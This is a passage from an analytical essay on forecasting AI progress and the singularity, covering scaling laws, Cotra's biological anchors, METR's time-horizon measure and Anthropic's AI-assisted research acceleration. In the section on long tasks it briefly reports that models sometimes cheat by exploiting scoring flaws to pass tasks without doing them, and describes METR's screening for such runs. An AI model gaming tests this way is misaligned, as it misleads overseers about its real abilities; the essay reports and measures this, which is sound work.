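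Felten answered in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential by changing the scale, and argued for using the most natural scale. He thought this was Elo for chess, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and use it to divide players into classes that are each 200 points wide. A reader objected that chess results only rank players, so any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

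The concession weakens his case against Good, because the equation for d*I*/d*t* depends on the scale used for intelligence. A feedback loop would depend on how much faster better machines make research, and neither Elo points nor odds measure that. But the choice of scale doesn't explain slow progress in every field. Weather forecasting errors are measured in degrees Fahrenheit, a unit that wasn't designed to make progress look slow, and the gains there were still small and took a lot of computing power.

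A steady improvement can have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold. Felten gives a simple model of this in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. Suppose people get 8 percent of cases wrong on a task, and a machine starts at 32 percent and halves its error rate every two years. For the first four years, the machine is no better than people. In the next two years, its error rate falls to 4 percent, which is half of all the possible improvement over people. The two years after that add another quarter. Over a long period, the machine's value looks like a single step.

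Felten thought such steps fell well short of a singularity because performance at each task has a ceiling. Chess programs became almost unbeatable, and human life went on much as before. That is fair for chess, but the effect would be much larger if machines crossed the threshold in many tasks within a few years of one another, or in AI research itself, and the model allows for either.

### Scaling laws

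Researchers now study the link between computing power and ability through neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as developers train it with more computing power. For language models, the error is usually the "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, when developers divide the computing power well between a larger model and more training, the loss *L* falls as a power of the training compute *C*:

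*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Each time the loss falls by the same percentage, compute must grow by the same factor, much as in Thompson and colleagues' five fields. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found a better balance between model size and the amount of text. They also added a minimum loss to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly.

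Although an exponent of 0.05 means that loss falls slowly as computing power grows, small reductions in loss went along with large changes in what models could do. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, struggled with arithmetic on longer numbers. Five years later, models trained with far more compute and better methods reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, concludes that AI has improved since 2020 because companies built giant data centres. At least over this range, then, more computing power has brought more ability.

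The objection about cost has held up better. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) interprets OpenAI's GPT-5 as a sign that the company expected weaker returns from more text prediction than from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of computing power, so this is evidence about how best to use that power, not evidence that it has stopped helping. But it does mean that a scaling law fitted to text prediction covers a shrinking part of what developers do.

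### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful forecast that starts from the brain. In a 2020 draft report, she estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the brain to estimate the computing power needed to train an AI, whereas Kurzweil had used it to estimate the computing power needed to run one. Her method, as summarised by Epoch AI, has two parts.

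First, she estimated how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods. She used six comparisons, or "anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Training operations, middle estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| All the computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
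| Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All the computing done by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. A brain running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years. Cotra's figure for that anchor is much higher, partly because engineers' designs usually start out less efficient than nature's.

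She then estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative model. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the output of the largest economy. These assumptions gave an 8 percent chance that training such a model would be affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

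Yudkowsky thought the exercise repeated Moravec's mistake. He argued that evolution and brains use computing power in their own ways, so the amounts they use are a poor guide to what an engineer would need. He also expected researchers to find new methods long before the brute-force route became affordable, so he thought 2050 was too late. Holden Karnofsky defended the report on his blog Cold Takes as the best available method for a best guess, and as more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model's forecast depended mainly on the assumption that Moore's Law continues. He also noted that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about recognising images.

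Cotra soon moved her dates earlier. By 2022, according to a comparison by Epoch AI, she gave transformative AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2050, with a median of 2040. Her main reason was that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the larger changes, and that such an AI might need only the kinds of training that use less computing power.

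In his retrospective, Alexander asks which of the original assumptions had failed, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's model and to Tom Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computing quite well. But "effective compute", training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that gap came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

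Cotra's middle anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ operations, is 100 billion times GPT-3's training compute. By a rough calculation, effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would reach the anchor in about 20 years, by 2040. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take less than 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's own median was later because she expected growth in spending to slow. Crox reran Davidson's model with the measured rates and got 2030.

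Alexander counts this in the method's favour, since 2030 fits what many people in the field now expect. But agreement with other forecasts is weaker support than agreement with an actual event would be. He also thinks the anchor with the shortest feedback is ruled out, because AI models can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. But the anchor concerns how soon a model gets feedback in training, not how long a task it can do afterwards. If models trained largely to predict the next word can work for hours, the anchors that require less computing power look more plausible.

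The retrospective finds Yudkowsky's criticisms partly right. No wholly new method has replaced deep learning, so progress stayed measurable in the way Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that her date looked too late and that a forecast with several unknown inputs can fail because of one of them.

### Gains from algorithms and gains from hardware

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same result. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that image-recognition networks from 2019 could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, with 1/44 of the training compute. The table compares their result with other estimates.

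| What improved | Time to halve the computing needed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Optimisation software, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9× |
| Six fields reviewed by Katja Grace in 2013 | 13 to 36 months | 1.3× to 1.9× |
| Cotra's assumption for transformative AI | 24 to 36 months | 1.3× to 1.4× |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |

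The language-model estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. Cotra had assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown measured, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at a transformative model that nobody has built. Alexander attributes the error to the difficulty of the task. Researchers have already found most of the ways to save computing power on an easy task, while more remain at the frontier, so measured rates can differ tenfold.

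Ho's estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring the loss of efficiency. Their experiments explained less than a tenfold gain, and other published results added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. Algorithms for small models therefore improved far more slowly than Ho's estimate implies.

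This makes it hard to separate algorithms from hardware. Taken at face value, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms accounts for 46 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, while chips that get 1.4 times faster each year account for only 14 percent. If chips stopped improving and everything else continued to grow at the same rate, effective compute would still grow more than sevenfold a year. But if the largest algorithmic gains appear only in larger models, slower growth in computing power would slow those gains. Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage would reduce the number they could try.

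## Extrapolating AI capability instead of chips

Forecasters who start from computing power have to guess how much of it a given ability requires, and estimates based on the brain have been unreliable. Since 2025, many forecasters have avoided this guess by extending a trend in what AI models can do. The chart they use most comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it to Moore's chart of chip density and describes it as the curve people now use to judge the AI boom.

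Such a chart was hard to make because AI tests soon become too easy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that once models get nearly every question right, researchers write a harder test whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. METR needed a unit that would work for both weak and strong models, and chose the time a task takes a human.

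### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. The current set has 228, from a few seconds' work to more than eight hours'.
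2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it uses estimates.
3. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve to the results, giving the probability of success, *p*, on a task that takes people a time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

5. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The number *s* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
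6. METR plots *h* against the model's release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line.

Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, has an *h* of about 12 hours and an *s* of about 0.6. On the curve, its predicted chance of success is 70 percent for a three-hour task and 40 percent for a 24-hour one.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The human times come from people new to the task, so METR compares a model with a new hire or a freelancer, not with someone who knows the project.

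### From minutes to hours

The table shows how the horizon has grown. The first three rows come from estimates METR (2026) published in January. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. The next three rows are corrected values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
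|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
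| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | – |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR needs a model to fail enough tasks to pin down its horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little data to set the upper end of its interval. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein as warning that the estimate is very noisy. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

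On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

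### How the window changes the forecast

METR's published doubling time for the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. It is 196 days using all models since 2019, 131 days using models since 2023, and 89 days using models since 2024. The next table extends each trend from 16 hours in spring 2026, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
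|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 660 days (early 2028) | 1,370 days (about the end of 2029) |
| 2023 | 131 days | 440 days (mid-2027) | 910 days (autumn 2028) |
| 2024 | 89 days | 300 days (early 2027) | 620 days (late 2027) |

The dates for a working month differ by one year, and the dates for a working year differ by two. This disagreement is much smaller than the one over the brain's computing power, but it matters a great deal to anyone planning for 2027.

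The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The revision raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent.

Fitting the trend to a longer record gives a steadier estimate of its slope, as Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors implies. But developers changed their methods in 2024, when they began to rely on reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. If that change permanently raised the rate of progress, the older data are misleading and a shorter record is better. But if it only gave a one-off boost, a trend fitted to the last two years would be misleading.

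William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to be careful with the slope. He re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 took relatively little improvement. Later growth did not benefit in this way, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range in February 2025. The horizon grew twelvefold in the following year, doubling about every 100 days.

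### Long tasks, cheating and the 50 percent bar

METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that even the measured times come from a very small and biased sample of people close to METR.

A consistent error in the human times would have little effect on the forecast. If people actually needed half as long for every task, every horizon would be half as long, and the trend line would reach any given length one doubling later, which is three to six and a half months for the three doubling times above. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope, and the estimated times for the longest tasks could easily contain such an error.

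Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of difficulty. He also objects to the 50 percent bar, a success rate few employers would accept from a worker. METR also reports horizons at 80 percent and says they have grown at a similar rate, but the choice of bar affects how individual models compare. At 50 percent, Opus 4.6 has twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but at 80 percent its horizon is only four minutes longer. The gain that impressed people in February 2026 was therefore mostly on tasks that the model still often failed.

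Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99 percent reliability gives a time horizon of about 20 seconds. This estimate is not very trustworthy, and METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 percent because a few faulty tasks could distort them. Still, it illustrates that a model with a 12-hour horizon may be far from doing work that nobody has to check.

Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring to pass a task without doing it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs in its records, and several people then review them. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of doubtful passes can considerably shift a strong model's horizon. In January, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, partly because some were easy to cheat on.

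METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing and because a ceiling can't be estimated reliably from early data. The second reason is stronger, since a logistic curve also looks exponential at first. An exponential is therefore a sensible default for the next year or two, but the data don't rule out a ceiling beyond that.

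### Tests and real work

The most important objection is that METR's tasks differ from most jobs. Each task has clear instructions and a definite right answer, and a model doesn't have to work with colleagues or recover from a serious mistake. METR agrees, and found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored much lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests were used.

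In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam compared METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than the trend implies, and that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the extrapolated trend.

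Workplace data are also biased, because people choose which tasks to give to a model. If staff hand over one-hour jobs out of habit, the data will show one-hour tasks even if the model could do longer ones. That could explain why the measured task length is low, and perhaps why it grew slowly over four months. If habit fully explains the gap, the gap should close as people get used to delegating longer tasks.

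AI may improve faster on tests than at real work because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which coding and mathematics provide. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check tasks might not have seen the same acceleration. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR reports similar exponential trends in these areas, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

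The time horizon is a reasonable guide to how soon AI will do longer programming tasks that a computer can check. Using it to predict when AI will automate research requires a further assumption about how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to choosing which questions to study.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes another route around the problem of worn-out tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Suppose a model has capability *C* and a test has difficulty *D*. The expected score is

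1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, a computer can estimate every *C* and *D* together. An old test that everyone now passes still helps to place older models, and a new one places the latest.

On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen fairly steadily, by roughly 15 points a year.

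The index, which uses different tests, supports METR's finding that progress sped up around 2024. The index grows linearly while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, but both can describe the same progress because they use different units. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the horizon doubled about six times, or about four points per doubling.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If he is right, nobody can tell from these charts whether AI is accelerating in any deep sense. Felten's argument over chess ratings had the same problem. The time horizon has one advantage, which is that a month of human work means something outside the test. A forecaster can ask what would happen if AI could do month-long tasks, and needn't decide how much more intelligent that would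 make it.

### An argument that does not need Moore's Law

A straight line on METR's chart already implies very rapid change. Singularitarians who follow Good expect the line to bend upwards, because they think AI will help to improve AI. The philosopher David Chalmers set out this argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will probably build an AI as intelligent as a human, that one more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and that repeating the process will produce machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He allowed that "defeaters", such as disasters or a decision to stop, could prevent this.

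The argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. That takes six years if a generation lasts a month and 73 years if it lasts a year. This reasoning doesn't require chips to improve, although better chips would help.

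Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, accepts that machines may surpass people but doubts that their improvement will run away. If each gain is half the one before, a machine that starts at 100 and first improves by 10 will never reach 120, however often it redesigns itself. Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to learn. His example is that deep learning had become far better at recognising speech without helping anyone to improve deep learning. That example is now out of date, because language models write much of the code that AI researchers use.

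Some of Walsh's other arguments are weaker. He notes that faster thinking alone won't teach a dog chess, and that even a machine that improved exponentially couldn't solve some mathematical problems. Both points are true, but Good and Chalmers rely on better design as well as speed, and a machine could be far better than people at research without being able to solve those problems.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth of several orders of magnitude, and that predicting such extraordinary growth requires correspondingly strong evidence. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a modest difference in ability led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one example from the start of a field, when discoveries were easy, doesn't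 show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

He argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. Anyone fishing there catches the easy fish first, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem. His main example is the eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found in the chip industry.

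Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how fast ideas get harder compared with how fast the supply of research grows. Let *A* be the quality of the technology, and suppose machines do all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to *A*. Suppose also that the effort needed for each further 1 percent improvement grows as *A*^β. Then

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(1 − β)

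Growth slows down if β is greater than 1, is exponential if β equals 1, and keeps accelerating, as in a hyperbola, if β is less than 1. In chips, the effort needed rose 18-fold while density rose about a millionfold, which gives a β of about 0.2. Thorstad uses chips to show that ideas get harder to find, but they got harder to find slowly enough that growth would have kept accelerating if machines could have done all the research and their output had grown with chip density.

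The condition is demanding, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies directly to it. If one-tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can run at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. People still have to build factories and power plants, and training runs take months. This is a good objection to growth without limit, but it is less reassuring about the near future, because research at ten times today's pace would fit a decade of progress into a year.

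Thorstad also challenged singularitarians to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and said nobody had done so. A year later, METR published such a measure, based on how long tasks take humans. Thorstad could still reply that human working time isn't a measure of intelligence, and that six years of growth on programming tasks falls far short of the sustained growth the hypothesis requires.

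### The pace of research at Anthropic

Until recently, almost all the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the second estimate.

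Neither figure measures how much faster research goes. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, she would finish projects only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, lead author of the time-horizon paper, analyzes such limits to estimate how much a researcher's output rises when coding speeds up. She could gain more if she can replace some of her thinking with experiments that are easy to run.

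In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) explains that this threshold matters because Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

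METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but much less confident in attributing about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI had raised the pace of progress by roughly 70 percent.

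This is the best evidence so far that the feedback Good described has begun, but it has serious gaps:

- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), on the ground that the details would help other developers to go faster.
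- The estimate varies with the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and a fall to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.
- The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR raised both points itself, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

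Employees reported far larger effects, saying in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and vague questions, and noted that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

The evidence for acceleration also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. That reading fits the steady rise of Epoch AI's public index, but he thinks it fails once the unreleased models are included.

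In an intelligence explosion, feedback would raise the pace of AI progress again and again. Anthropic's scores have sped up only once, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and that rate has held steady for a year. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident about this. Progress well beyond twice the earlier pace, while computing power grows at its usual rate, would be evidence of an explosion.

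### AI 2027 as a worked case

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that combines METR's trend with feedback from AI speeding up AI research. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes vastly more intelligent than people by the end of that year. They considered this timing likely but not certain.

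One of their forecasting models extended the time horizon along a curve steeper than an exponential, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T*, all later ones together take a limited time:

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon reaches infinity in 45 months. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. He objected that there was little evidence for this curve, that it matched past data poorly, and that it made the forecast nearly independent of how capable AI was at the start.

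If AI can do 15-minute tasks at the start, the curve reaches tasks that take a working year after about 34 months. If it can do only 15-second tasks, the curve gets there after 39 months. Making the starting task length sixty times shorter therefore delays the result by just five months, compared with more than two years on an ordinary exponential with the same doubling time. The forecast also gave weight to a plain exponential, and its authors accepted several of titotal's corrections and revised the model.

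Titotal was right about the curve. In METR's own comparison, a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted the data to March 2025 worse than an exponential did. But the time horizon then grew faster than its long-run trend, so a forecast that assumed a constant seven-month doubling time would have been too low.

In February 2026, the forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the superhuman programmer they predicted for March 2027 would arrive in March 2028.

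The later evidence is mixed. In Naam's workplace data, AI is well behind the scenario on real research tasks and falling further behind, but Zvi reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress by late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. It assumes that algorithms account for about half of all progress and computing power for the rest. To raise the overall pace by 70 percent, as METR's figures suggest, AI would therefore have to make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast, somewhat more than the scenario has for October 2026. Both readings can be correct, because METR measured improvement on well-defined tests and Naam looked at everyday research, where AI has so far been much less useful.

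## What no trend can predict

Even if a trend continues as expected, it predicts only the future value of the quantity it measures. Singularitarians also want to know when a particular invention will arrive and how it will change human life. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can know such things in advance, however good the data are.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper aimed the best-known argument of this kind at historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its future. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, recounts that he first thought he had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He later added what he considered a strictly logical refutation:

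1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise rests on a supposed contradiction. If someone could work out today what scientists will discover in 2040, that person would already have made the discovery.

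Alasdair MacIntyre gave a version of this argument in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel.

Both arguments rule out predicting what will be discovered, but not every forecast requires that. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing any of the inventions. The Stone Age forecaster could also have predicted that people would one day move heavy loads more easily, without saying how. Popper himself accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

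This reply works best when a trend depends on many small discoveries. Chip density rose through thousands of separate improvements, so the failure of any one hardly affected the total. A trend can give a rough date for human-level AI if getting there requires only more improvements of the kind researchers already make. But if it requires one new idea, there are no other discoveries to average over, and Popper's second premise applies in full. Forecasters disagree about which is the case.

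MacIntyre's argument is also a problem for Kurzweil's predictions of particular inventions. The robots that Kurzweil expected to travel through the brain's capillaries do not exist, and nobody knows all the steps needed to build them. Anyone who predicts when they will arrive has to guess how hard the unknown steps will be.

### Seeing past the horizon

Vinge's claim that human models fail once greater-than-human minds exist raises a similar problem. If people can't foresee what follows the singularity, it is unclear how they can date or describe it. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, from behind which no light escapes, and discusses the prospect that the singularity will arrive by around 2045.

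Dating a horizon doesn't require seeing past it. Astronomers calculate the radius of a black hole's horizon from its mass:

*r* = 2*GM*/*c*²

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass and *c* the speed of light. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, the radius is about three kilometres. Vinge likewise didn't contradict himself when he extended a hardware trend up to the point where he thought prediction would fail. But astronomers have a theory that tells them where the horizon is. Vinge had no formula for how capable a machine must be before human models stop working, and machines can surpass people at chess without making the rest of the world unpredictable.

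Vinge's horizon is a bigger problem for Kurzweil, who puts the singularity sixteen years after machines match people. If Vinge is right, forecasters can't rely on today's trends for those sixteen years, because smarter minds would be doing much of the research. Kurzweil can keep his date by denying that human models fail, as he did in 2001. But then his singularity is a period of very fast change, and he has to argue separately that it would be a rupture.

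Describing life after the singularity is harder than dating it. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, which writers often present as a threat to human existence, from one in which people enhance themselves and overcome disease and ageing. Both descriptions assume some knowledge of what happens after the singularity. A partial defence of such predictions is that a novice playing a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result. However, the novice can do this because he knows the grandmaster is trying to win, whereas a superhuman machine's aims are themselves in doubt.

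None of the curves shows the discontinuity itself. Eden concludes that careful accounts of the singularity combine acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom he discusses, accepts the first two but rejects the third. Chaisson tracks the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second, in galaxies, living things and aeroplanes, and sees no reason to treat the next step as more important than earlier increases in complexity. He could be wrong, since a step that is minor on a cosmic scale might still transform human life. More data on computing speed would not settle the disagreement.

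### What to compare AI with

Popper also argued that observers can't find a law by watching a single process. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he says that even the most careful study of one caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. People have observed only one technological civilisation, so they lack the many earlier cases that let biologists predict what a caterpillar will become.

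This is a serious objection to the Law of Accelerating Returns as a law of all history. It is much weaker against forecasts about single technologies, since researchers can compare many of them, as Farmer and Lafond did. Popper also warned that a trend such as population growth can last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The doomsday equation, which appeared three years after his book, failed in that way.

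A technological singularity would have no precedent, so forecasters usually choose a reference class, a set of past events they consider similar enough to learn from. People who accept the same facts about AI can choose different classes and reach very different forecasts.

| AI compared with | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Density grew steadily through many small improvements | Fast, steady progress without a break |
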